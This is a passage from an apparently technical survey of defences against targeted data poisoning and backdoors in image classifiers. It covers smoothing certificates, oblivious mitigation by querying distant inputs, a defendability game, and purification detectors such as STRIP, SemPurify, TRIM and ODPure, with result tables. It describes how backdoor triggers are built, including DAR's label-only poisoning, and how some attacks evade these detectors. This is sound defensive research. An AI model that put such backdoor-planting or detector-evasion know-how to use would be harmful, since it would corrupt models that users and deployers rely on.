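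One of their smaller experiments comes closer to targeted poisoning, although the attacker did not try to induce a particular wrong label. They chose five test images of birds and, for each one, altered the 500 closest training images of birds, which is 1% of CIFAR-10. The average certified radius of the five targets over three models fell from 0.63 to 0.26. Misclassified images count as zero, so the drop could mean that all five birds kept their correct label with a smaller margin or that some of them lost it. The experiment shows that poisoning 1% of the training data can weaken the vote for a chosen image, but not how often it can reverse the vote.

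An attacker who does not expect noise may fare much worse. Mehra and colleagues also made poison for ordinary training, and it cut an ordinary network's accuracy on ships from 92.7% to 0.4%. A network trained on noisy versions of the same poisoned data scored 88.4%, almost the same as the 88.8% it achieved with clean data. They measured these accuracies on the underlying networks, without averaging predictions at test time, so the protection came entirely from the noise in training.

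No published experiment appears to isolate the case where a network trains normally on data containing a targeted poison and the defender adds noise only at test time.

### Certificates that cover the training data

Some smoothing schemes provide guarantees against targeted poisoning, but they randomise the training data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains the idea by treating training and a single prediction as one function that takes the training set as input. Smoothing can then make the prediction insensitive to small changes in the training set. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applied this idea to backdoors and tested it on handwritten ones and sevens.

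*RAB* (2020) is the best-known scheme of this kind. It makes many noisy versions of the possibly poisoned training set, trains a separate classifier on each, and combines their predictions. The resulting certificate compares training sets rather than test inputs. If it covers every change the attacker could have made, the prediction is the same as the scheme would have given with clean data, though that prediction may still be wrong. This guarantee applies to unmodified targets, which the immunisation theorem leaves out.

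Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, generalise *RAB* by also leaving out most of the training data. Each round draws a random subsample, adds noise to its images and to the test input, trains a model and records its prediction. They used 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With Gaussian noise, the strength of the guarantee depends on the ratio

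r = √(s · ε_f² + ε_te²) / σ

where s is the number of poisons in the subsample, ε_f is the most that the attacker can change a training image, and ε_te is the most that the attacker can change the test input. A smaller r means a stronger guarantee.

In targeted poisoning ε_te is zero, so only the training images remain in the formula. If the defender used separate noise strengths for training and testing, the test-time strength would not appear in it. Noise on the test input therefore adds nothing to this guarantee against targeted poisoning. Removing the noise from training, however, would leave no guarantee for any subsample that contains a poisoned image.

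The guarantees are also far from covering a typical attack. *RAB* keeps all the poisons, so its noise has to be comparable to their combined change. If an attacker alters every colour value in 500 CIFAR-10 images by 8/255, each image moves by about 1.7 and the whole set by about 39. Noise on that scale would be roughly a hundred times as strong as the σ = 0.35 that Rose and Oprea used in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, and it would destroy the images.

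Subsampling helps because each model is trained on fewer poisoned examples. When distinguishing ones from sevens under a backdoor attack, *RAB* lost all useful certified accuracy once the poison budget exceeded 0.5%, whereas Rose and Oprea's method kept more than 45% certified accuracy at a budget of 2%. But the added noise soon stops improving the guarantee as the attacker is allowed larger changes to each image. On MNIST, with changes up to a distance of 2, the guarantee was almost the same as with subsampling alone.

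Subsampling alone requires very small training sets, because its certificate assumes that a single poisoned image is enough to corrupt a model. With a poison budget of 1%, a random subsample drawn with replacement will probably contain no poison only if it has at most 68 images, which is too few to train most useful image classifiers. All these schemes also require the training data and enough computation to train hundreds or thousands of models, so a defender who has only a finished model cannot use them.

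## Correcting a prediction by querying distant inputs

Averaging over nearby inputs fails when the attacker has corrupted the target's whole neighbourhood. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (STOC 2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have the defender query the model at inputs far from the target and calculate the target's label from the answers. They prove that, for some kinds of data, this corrects the model's answer on any input the attacker chooses. This is a form of *local mitigation*, because it gives the defender a trustworthy label for one input without changing the model.

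They use the word "backdoor" for any attack in which an attacker picks, from all the models with good average accuracy, one that serves their purpose. This includes targeted poisoning. In their main example, a tax agency buys a model that screens filings for fraud. The seller could charge tax evaders for a trigger, a secret way of writing their address that makes the model pass their filings. The seller could also build in a list of favoured people whose filings always pass. These people's filings are as ordinary as the aeroplane photograph, and the proofs cover them too.

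"Oblivious" means the defender never tries to detect whether an attack took place. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown that detection can be impossible for anyone who cannot break standard cryptography, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) continues that line of work. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

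### A program that corrects its own sums

The underlying idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around as on a clock, and gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and calls P three times:

C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )

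The inner calls give x + u and y − u, and u cancels out in the outer call. Each call fails 15% of the time. By the union bound, which adds these probabilities, the chance that at least one of the three calls fails is at most 45%. C is therefore right at least 55% of the time. The user can repeat C with fresh values of u and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 0.1% of the time with 1,001 repetitions. A problem that allows this has *random self-reducibility*, meaning that anyone who can solve random instances of it can solve every instance.

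This version works only because the errors fall at random. If n is 1,000, an attacker who wants 7 + 5 to come out as 13 can make P's answer one too high whenever the first number is 7. This corrupts only one in 1,000 possible additions, but every run of C(7, +, 5) begins with one of them, so the answer is almost always 13. To resist an attacker, each query, taken on its own, must be a completely random input.

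Alam and Saalmann describe a method with this property for polynomials in modular arithmetic. In the simplest case, the true function f is linear and the modulus is a prime such as 101. The defender picks a random vector b, queries the model at x_t + b and x_t + 2b, and uses the identity

f(x_t) = 2f(x_t + b) − f(x_t + 2b)

Because b is random, each query is equally likely to be any input, whatever the target is. If the model is wrong on at most a sixth of all inputs, the chance that either of the two answers is wrong is at most a third, wherever the attacker put the errors. Repeating the queries with a new random b each time and taking a majority vote then recovers the true value.

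### Extrapolating along a line

The same trick fails for ordinary real numbers, which do not wrap around. The point x_t + 2b may lie outside the range of possible inputs, and even when it lies inside, it is no longer a uniformly random input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found another way to choose the two points. They assume that the inputs fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) evenly and that the true labels are close to a linear function of the input's n numbers. The defender then proceeds as follows:

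1. Pick a random input x.
2. Draw the line that starts at the target x_t, passes through x and ends at the edge of the region. Call its length t.
3. Pick another point x′ on this line. Its distance r′ from the target is random, with probability density n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ at distance r.
4. Query the model f at both points and extend the straight line through the two answers back to the target.
5. Repeat many times, discard the pairs that lie too close together, and take the median of the remaining estimates.

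If x lies at distance r from the target, the estimate in step 4 is

(r · f(x′) − r′ · f(x)) / (r − r′)

Suppose the two points lie at distances 0.95 and 0.98 from the target, and the model's answers there are 3.10 and 3.04. The answers fall by 0.06 over a distance of 0.03, which is a slope of −2, so the value at the target should be 3.10 + 2 × 0.95 = 5. This estimate doesn't use the model's own answer at the target, so it would be 5 even if that answer were −3.

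Step 3 does not pick x′ evenly along the line because, when inputs have many numbers, almost all of the region's volume is near its edge. In 20 dimensions, a ball of half the radius contains only 1/2²⁰ of the volume, or about one millionth. Picking evenly along a line from the centre would put half of the queries into that inner ball, where an attacker could corrupt every prediction without visibly reducing the model's accuracy. With the density in step 3, x′ is exactly as likely as x to fall in any given part of the region, so the model is as accurate on x′ as on any random input.

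Corrupting the target's neighbourhood therefore doesn't help the attacker. If the target is at the centre of a 20-dimensional ball, an attacker could corrupt every point within 79% of the radius and still affect only 1% of the inputs. Any vote among noisy copies inside that zone would return the attacker's answer. With the two-point method, each queried point would have about a 1% chance of falling in the zone, and a few bad estimates have little effect on the median. To spoil the median, the attacker would have to corrupt so many ordinary inputs that an accuracy test would reveal the attack.

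### The price in accuracy

The main theorem for linear functions requires a very accurate model. To get within δ of the true function's value at the target, the defender needs a model whose outputs are within δ/(20n) of the correct labels on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions and a tolerance of δ = 0.1, those outputs must be within 0.1/400 = 0.00025 of the correct labels. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, they would have to be within about 0.0000016.

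Extrapolation causes the loss of accuracy. Both points are usually far from the target and close to each other, so a small error in either answer changes the line's slope and causes a large error at the target. In the example above, changing 3.04 to 3.041 moves the estimate from 5 to about 4.97, an error more than 30 times as large. The gap between the points typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the error grows in proportion to n.

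The number of queries, by contrast, does not depend on n. With 3,200 repetitions, which take at most 6,400 queries, the median has at most about a 0.02% chance of falling outside the tolerance. The correction itself needs no labelled examples, but the defender needs some to check that the model is accurate enough. In small cases, however, anyone with clean data can more easily calculate the function directly. For example, an exactly linear function of 20 numbers has 21 unknown coefficients, and 21 labelled examples are normally enough to calculate them.

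An attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the tolerance. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give an improved version that prevents a consistent bias, assuming that any noise in the true labels is harmless and symmetric. The defender estimates the attacker's bias by comparing the model's outputs with correct labels on random examples, then subtracts it. The error then grows only from δ/n to δ/n^(1/10) when n is large enough. However, with the constants in their proof, it takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ labelled examples before the bound on the chance of failure at the stated precision falls below 100%. The method may work with far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

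They also extend the basic method from linear functions to polynomials of degree d. The defender queries d + 1 points on the line, fits a curve through the answers, and reads off its value at the target. The accuracy requirement becomes extreme:

required accuracy = δ / (4 · (80nd²)^d)

For a quadratic function of 20 numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Better algorithms cannot remove this problem entirely. On a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the function 1 − ‖x‖² equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.02 on all but about one in 30 trillion inputs. A model that outputs 0 everywhere is therefore accurate to within 0.02 on almost all inputs if the true function is 1 − ‖x‖², and perfectly accurate if the true function is 0. The defender cannot tell by querying this model whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use functions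 of this kind to prove that, when the defender must recover the true value, the error must grow by some power of n that rises with the degree.

These results all concern numerical outputs. A class label that jumps from −1 to 1 at a boundary is not close to a linear function or any low-degree polynomial. For yes-or-no labels, the defender can use *global mitigation*, which produces an entire clean model. It applies when the inputs are uniformly random bit strings and the true function combines a few strong patterns, as a shallow decision tree does. The defender finds the patterns by querying the suspect model, then uses clean labelled examples to measure each pattern's weight. Only the patterns carry over from the suspect model to the new one. For a decision tree that checks at most three bits per input, the proof requires the suspect model to be right on about 99.96% of inputs.

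### Why no method works for all data

The defender has to know the input distribution and what kind of function the true labels follow. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard the second condition as the only real security assumption, because a defender can check the model's accuracy but usually has to assume that the true function is simple.

A defender who can only query the model cannot avoid assumptions of this kind. With enough clean labelled examples, a defender can always ignore the suspect model and train a new one, so mitigation is worthwhile only if it takes less data or computation. A theorem Feldman published in 2009 implies that no method can achieve this for every distribution of data. If a method could, someone with only labelled examples could treat them as the only possible inputs and answer the method's queries by looking up the labels. The method would then produce an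 accurate model without any suspect model to query, so the queries cannot have saved more than a constant factor.

This argument does not apply if the method works only for uniformly distributed inputs, because a limited set of examples leaves most of the region empty. Uniform inputs alone are not enough, however. If each input's label were set by a separate coin toss, the defender could learn nothing about one input by querying another. The defender could only keep a table of answers, which labelled examples would fill just as well.

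### What photographs or text would need

To correct the label of the aeroplane photograph in this way, a defender would need a rule for generating groups of pictures that each look like a random photograph but whose labels together determine the aeroplane's label, and no such rule is known. The labels of a dog and a lorry give no information about the label of a third picture. The points on a straight line between two photographs are double exposures, and a classifier's accuracy on normal photographs does not predict its accuracy on those. The classifier would not meet the accuracy requirements either. The linear theorem allows large errors on at most 1% of inputs, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the tests of hedge defence misclassified more than 5% of clean images.

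Some changes to an input preserve its label, such as photographing an object from a new angle or paraphrasing a sentence. But the resulting inputs are all versions of the target, and an attacker can corrupt the predictions for many versions at once, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with different views of a car.

Applying the method to a network's features changes nothing if the attacker has poisoned only the final layer, although it may look more promising because a classifier's final layer computes scores that are linear in the features. The poisoned layer is linear too, so any two points on a line through the target extrapolate to exactly the score that the layer already gives the target. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the defender would always get −0.5, the poisoned score. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires the *scores* to be accurate on nearly all inputs. A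 test set usually measures whether the *labels* are right, and they can stay right while the scores change a lot. Shafahi and colleagues' attacks, for example, rotated the decision boundary considerably but hardly lowered test accuracy.

The method also gives the wrong answer when the target is an exception to the general pattern, because it returns what a clean, simple function would output. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the images that clean models find hardest to classify were the easiest to poison, so attackers may well prefer such exceptions.

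Alam and Saalmann list as open questions whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way, and whether a defence could combine distant queries with nearby ones. One approach is to search for suitable rules automatically, as the system in *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) does for mathematical functions. These include the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that many neural networks use as a component. The rule for the sigmoid calculates its value at x from its values at r and x + r. This kind of search would not work for recognising an aeroplane in a picture, because there is no formula for that task that could be searched in this way.

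### When chance picks the target

A defender who can read the model's weights is not limited to queries. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when such a defender can recognise that an attacker has changed the model's answer on one particular input. They define a game with a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses how the inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from the class.
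2. Chance picks an input x_t from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x_t, but the two may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x_t. The defender has to say which.

Christiano and colleagues call x_t the backdoor trigger, but it is not altered, so it corresponds to the target input in targeted poisoning. The defender only has to detect that the prediction for x_t was changed, though if only two predictions are possible, this also reveals the correct one. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, define detection and mitigation separately, using a three-round protocol between a defender and an attacker. Their attacker creates malicious inputs at test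 time, so the protocol does not cover unaltered target inputs.

The game and the theory of local mitigation give the attacker nearly opposite powers.

| | Local mitigation (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) | Defendability game (Christiano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines the data and the true function | Nature | The attacker |
| Who picks the target | The attacker | Chance |
| What the defender can see | The model's answers to queries | The complete model |
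| Labelled examples | Correct ones, if the method needs any | Examples with labels from the suspect model |
| The defender's task | Give the label that a clean function would give | Say whether the answer has changed |

The random choice in step 2 is essential. If f* is f with one answer changed, then f is also f* with one answer changed, so the defender can't tell from the functions alone which is the original. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew x_t in advance, the original function could be the one that outputs 1 on x_t, and the changed function could output 1 on some other random input. Whichever function the defender received, it would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with a test input on which that function outputs 0. No defender could do better than guess,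 even though this is one of the simplest classes possible. When x_t is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f, the original function is unlikely to output 1 there, so an output of 1 is evidence of tampering.

Real attackers choose their targets, so they could pick a photograph on which clean models already make erratic predictions. An unexpected label would then be weak evidence of poisoning. The positive results of the game therefore apply best to attacks on ordinary inputs.

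### How small the change must be

With unlimited computing time, the outcome of the game depends on the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can thus win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, or o(1/VC) in mathematical notation.

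To see why the attacker wins above this threshold, suppose the class has VC dimension d and the attacker restricts the possible inputs to d points that the class can label in any way. The attacker labels them at random and then flips the label of x_t. This changes the labels of a 1/d share of the inputs, but a random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling, so the defender cannot detect the change.

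Below the threshold, the defender can use the suspect model to train replacements. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and predicts the label of the given input from these examples alone. The sample is small enough that, at least 80% of the time, it contains none of the inputs the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote contradicts the suspect model. Like the two-point method, this method draws random inputs from the whole distribution, so corrupting the inputs near the target does not help the attacker.

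A linear classifier of 20 yes-or-no features has a VC dimension of 21. By the constants in the proof, a defender wins 95% of the time if the attacker changed at most one answer in 6,300, and each prediction uses about 1,260 examples. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, often millions, so the guarantee would hold only if the attacker changed far fewer than one answer in a million. An attack that lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points changes at least one answer in 500, and against such an attack the theorem guarantees nothing better than a guess. But the theorem describes the worst case over all functions and distributions, so actual trained networks may be easier to defend.

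The general voting method takes exponential time, but some classes allow a fast defence. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, only one in 2ᵏ reaches a given leaf that is k questions deep. An attacker who wants to change very few answers therefore needs a very deep leaf. The defender can count the questions between the start of the tree and the leaf the given input reaches, and raise an alarm if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a limit of 20 questions would flag less than 0.1% of ordinary inputs. This defence needs only one evaluation and no noise. However, an attacker who could choose the target might pick an input that reaches a deep leaf in the original tree.

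### When the attacker can hide the change

For programs in general, a fast defence may be impossible even when the defender has the full code. Christiano and colleagues prove this for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several programs with identical behaviour it came from. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, adds an exception for x_t, and scrambles the result. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance at telling whether the answer on x_t is the original one.

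The attacker in this proof writes the program, whereas a data poisoner only influences what an honest training process learns. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it might produce networks that are hard to interpret in a looser sense.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that some poisoners cannot hide their work this well. If the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, then the model learned the rule from those labels. A defender with equally many labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger can learn it too by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

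The result is of little help against targeted poisoning. When an attack has only one target, the defender has no other examples from which to learn a rule. The proof also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, as feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching do.

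## Perturbing inputs to detect or disable backdoors

Researchers have often perturbed the inputs of poisoned models, but almost always to detect or destroy a backdoor's trigger. The simplest triggers are small patches, such as the few pixels that the BadNets attack stamps onto an image. Others cover the whole image, such as the faint pattern that the Blended attack mixes into every pixel or the very slight warp that WaNet applies.

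### Unusually stable predictions

STRIP, a detector from 2019, blends each input with several other images and examines the model's predictions for the blends. A blend of a cat and a lorry is hard to classify, so the model's prediction normally has low confidence. If the cat picture contains a trigger, the trigger often still works in the blend, and the model predicts the attacker's label with high confidence whatever the other image shows.

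STRIP measures this uncertainty as the average entropy over N blends:

H(x) = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_c p_{n,c} · log₂ p_{n,c}

Here p_{n,c} is the probability the model assigns to class c for blend n. The entropy of a prediction is 0 if one class has probability 1 and about 3.32 bits if ten classes are equally likely. The defender computes H for some clean images, chooses a threshold that only a few of these values fall below, and rejects every later input whose H is below it.

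The table shows an invented example with three classes and three blends. Each cell lists the probabilities of the three classes.

| Input | Blend 1 | Blend 2 | Blend 3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.33 bits |
| Image with a trigger | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 bits |
| Image whose label keeps changing | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.16 bits |

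With a threshold of 0.5 bits, STRIP accepts the clean image and rejects the one with the trigger. It also rejects the last image, although the predictions for it are as unstable as they could be, because the formula averages the uncertainty of separate predictions and does not measure whether they agree. Averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy would give 0.16 bits for the triggered image and 1.58 bits for the last one.

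STRIP did badly in tests on ImageNet classifiers that Lee, Kim and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. They used a threshold meant to reject 5% of clean images. Their tests included two versions of their own attack, DAR, which changes labels but no pixels in the training data. The attacker finds a pattern that a few per cent of clean images already share and relabels those images as the target class. The pattern is a small patch in one corner in the spatial version, and the broad distribution of light and dark in the frequency version. At test time, the attacker copies the pattern into another image to trigger the backdoor.

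| Attack | Clean images rejected | Attack success without STRIP | Attack success after STRIP's rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 5.8% | 99.1% | 95.0% |
| WaNet (warp) | 5.7% | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| Blended (faint pattern) | 5.5% | 99.9% | 26.5% |
| Refool (reflections) | 8.2% | 97.7% | 19.7% |
| Spatial DAR | 6.7% | 100.0% | 83.1% |
| Frequency DAR | 6.2% | 100.0% | 38.4% |

The result for BadNets is the most surprising, because a fixed patch is the simplest kind of trigger. Lee and colleagues do not explain it. Blending makes the trigger fainter too, and a small patch may stop working sooner than a pattern spread over the whole picture. But the type of trigger cannot be the whole explanation, because STRIP left the frequency version of DAR with a success rate of 95.8% on a smaller network and 38.4% on the larger one.

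### Uneven robustness to corruption

TeCo, a detector from 2023, replaces the blends with ordinary image corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. It increases the severity of each corruption and records the level at which the predicted label first changes. A clean image's label might change at level 3 under blur and fog and at level 4 under noise. The label of an image with a trigger might change at level 1 under blur but remain the attacker's label under the thickest fog. TeCo flags inputs whose levels differ widely between corruptions. It needs only the predicted labels, not the probabilities.

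In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. Their trigger, a chessboard pattern, made objects disappear from the detector's output. Moderate defocus blur reduced the attack's success from 99.9% to 34.5%, while changes in contrast hardly affected it. Performance on clean pictures fell more evenly across corruptions. They reason that a trigger is one simple pattern, which a given corruption either destroys or leaves intact, whereas the model recognises a real object by many features that degrade together.

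Both detectors can only reject a suspicious input. If the user needs an answer for that input, the defender has to remove the trigger.

### Removing the trigger and restoring the picture

The earliest purification methods were crude. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and fills the border with black, so that a trigger patch is no longer where it was during training. Later methods hid parts of the image and filled them in. One of these, BDMAE, looks for suspicious regions and refills them with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct missing parts of images. This suits a patch, which can be replaced using the clean image around it, but not a trigger pattern that covers the whole image.

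Diffusion models, which researchers also use to purify adversarial examples, allowed defenders to treat the whole image. ZIP (2023) damages the image, for example by blurring it, and uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail. SampDetox (2024) adds weak noise everywhere to destroy faint triggers, then restores the image. It compares the result with the original to locate conspicuous triggers, adds much stronger noise there, and restores the image again.

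A diffusion model has to invent whatever the blur or noise destroyed, and it may invent the wrong thing. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, try to prevent this by telling the model what the picture shows. Their method has four steps:

1. A separate image-tagging model examines the input. It produces tags such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and a list of numbers that describes the visual content in more detail.
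2. A blur or similar transformation damages the trigger.
3. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, redraws the picture. It takes the layout from the blurred image and the content from the tags and the numbers.
4. The suspect classifier labels the redrawn picture.

The defender needs no access to the classifier's weights or training data and no clean examples, but must trust the tagging model. Because the attacker has not poisoned that model, the trigger should not cause it to mislabel the image. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church as a dog, but the tags for the same picture still included "church" and none related to dogs.

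Yu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and compared SemPurify with older defences. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. The first three columns of numbers are attack success rates for individual triggers. Clean accuracy and the share of triggered images that regained their true label are averages over five attacks. The times are for larger images on one A100 graphics processor.

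| Defence | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Clean accuracy | True label restored | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 10.1% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 2.9% | 0.6% | 13.2% | 65.3% | 43.5% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 0.7% | 30.5% | 57.3% | 88.3% | 45.9% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 0.9% | 1.6% | 9.1% | 75.7% | 71.7% | 1.04 |
| SampDetox | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 78.1% | 74.5% | 12.2 |
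| SemPurify | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 0.51 |

BDMAE almost eliminates the patch trigger but works poorly against triggers that cover the whole image. With Blended, which overlays a faint cartoon on the picture, 97% of attacks still succeeded. ShrinkPad reduced Blended's success rate to 0.6% but restored the true label for only 37% of the triggered images. Most of the others received a label that was neither the true one nor the attacker's target. SemPurify restored the true label for 83%.

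On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, SemPurify reduced average attack success from 89.9% to 3.2% and clean accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. On images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, it reduced attack success from 99.8% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell by 7.3 points, from 98.1% to 90.8%. The model poisoned with WaNet lost the most clean accuracy, falling from 98.1% to 81.6%. Traffic signs differ in small details such as digits, which are easy to lose when a model redraws a blurred picture.

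Yu and colleagues also tested a poisoned version of CLIP on photographs of pets. SemPurify cut attack success from 99.3% to 3.2% and restored the true label for 93.3% of the triggered images.

### Refilling only the regions that matter

Redrawing the whole picture puts every detail at risk. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, present a method called TRIM, which changes only the regions that seem to cause the prediction:

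1. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the picture into regions. TRIM skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, since it probably shows the main object or the background.
2. For each remaining region, TRIM makes a copy of the picture in which only that region has new content that fits its surroundings.
3. If the suspect classifier gives a copy a different label from the original, TRIM marks the region.
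4. TRIM refills all the marked regions of the original picture together and submits the result for the final prediction.

TRIM also stores a description of every region it has checked, so it can recognise a trigger that reappears in a later image without testing it again.

With a poison budget of 10%, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten ImageNet classes, average attack success fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. The undefended ImageNet average was lower because one of the five attacks worked only 10.5% of the time. With TRIM, attack success on CIFAR-10 was also low when the attacker used two separate patches (3.5%) or a trigger scattered in several pieces (2.0%).

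The results are weak evidence about how TRIM handles triggers that cover the whole image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report about 6% attack success for Blended, but they describe the triggers in that comparison as 3 by 3 pixels, so their version of Blended appears to be a small, faint patch. If a trigger covered the whole image, refilling one region would leave the rest of the trigger in place. The label might then stay the same for every copy, and TRIM would mark nothing. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a similar problem with two patches, where one can keep the attacker's label in place while TRIM tests the other.

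TRIM was weakest against input-aware attacks, which generate a different trigger for every image. It reduced their success rate from 98.1% to 16.3%. Its store of known triggers helps little against these attacks because the triggers do not repeat. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also warn that such triggers can evade defences that examine inputs, and that these defences add delays and false alarms.

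The published running times are hard to reconcile. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that a diffusion model takes 5.87 seconds to refill one region of an ImageNet picture, and that each picture has about 50 regions. Testing every region separately would take about five minutes per picture, but elsewhere they report about 7 seconds of refilling per picture. With the store, only 28% of the regions still needed refilling after 1,000 pictures. For small images, a much simpler algorithm fills a region in 0.02 seconds.

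### Voting over many restored versions

No single corruption destroys every trigger, so ODPure, a purification defence by Zeng and colleagues, applies 15 kinds of corruption to each image at three levels of severity. A diffusion-based model restores the 45 corrupted images, and the suspect object detector then runs on all of them. ODPure groups the detected boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position. It discards groups with too few boxes, normally fewer than ten, and keeps the box with the highest confidence from each remaining group. The detector should find a real object in most of the restored images, but should find an object that exists only because of the trigger in few of them.

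The restoration step was essential. Without it, the attack that makes objects disappear still succeeded 94.5% of the time on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, compared with 25.4% for the full method. The attack probably succeeded because too few of the damaged pictures showed the hidden objects clearly enough for ten boxes to agree.

Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and replaced the chessboard with a plain white patch. The table gives attack success on COCO for two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

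| Attack | Detector | Chessboard, before and after ODPure | White patch, before and after ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects get a wrong label | YOLO | 94.6% → 1.5% | 95.0% → 62.3% |
| Objects get a wrong label | Faster R-CNN | 91.9% → 16.3% | 91.1% → 70.9% |
| Objects disappear | YOLO | 99.9% → 25.4% | 96.1% → 56.4% |
| Objects disappear | Faster R-CNN | 81.7% → 28.0% | 86.6% → 38.5% |
| A false object appears | YOLO | 99.8% → 0.0% | 88.2% → 57.0% |
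| A false object appears | Faster R-CNN | 95.4% → 0.0% | 92.6% → 51.2% |

The white patch was much harder to remove than the chessboard, even though it was smaller in four of these six cases. The paper's main text reports a reduction in attack success of over 60%, but the reduction never exceeds 56% in the detailed results. Zeng and colleagues explain that a plain patch has no fine texture for the corruptions to destroy, so the restoration model may treat it as part of the scene. A cartoon ball sticker, which has more texture, was easier to remove than the white patch in most cases.

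ODPure preserves the detector's accuracy better than ZIP. Under the attack that mislabels objects in COCO, YOLO's average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects, was 52.0% with ODPure and 30.6% with ZIP, compared with 52.8% before the attack. However, ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Zeng and colleagues recommend it for checks that don't need to happen in real time, such as safety audits.

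### How far to trust the results

Different groups have obtained very different results for ZIP. Yu and colleagues found that Blended had a success rate of 4.6% against ZIP on ten ImageNet classes, whereas Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found 88.1%. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own defence that corrects the model's internal activations, reports that ZIP restored the true label for 27% of CIFAR-10 images with a BadNets patch, compared with 82% in Yu and colleagues' tests. Across the 21 combinations of model, dataset and attack that Ahlers and colleagues tested, ZIP restored between 0.6% and 69.9% of the true labels.

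The experiments differ in their networks, poison budgets and triggers, which probably explains part of the disagreement. But each group was also comparing ZIP with its own method, so it had little reason to tune ZIP carefully. SemPurify, TRIM and ODPure are too new to have had many independent tests, and their scores may fall as ZIP's did. Results can also depend heavily on the data alone. In Yu and colleagues' tests, SampDetox reduced Blended's success to 0.7% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 97.7% on the larger ImageNet photographs.

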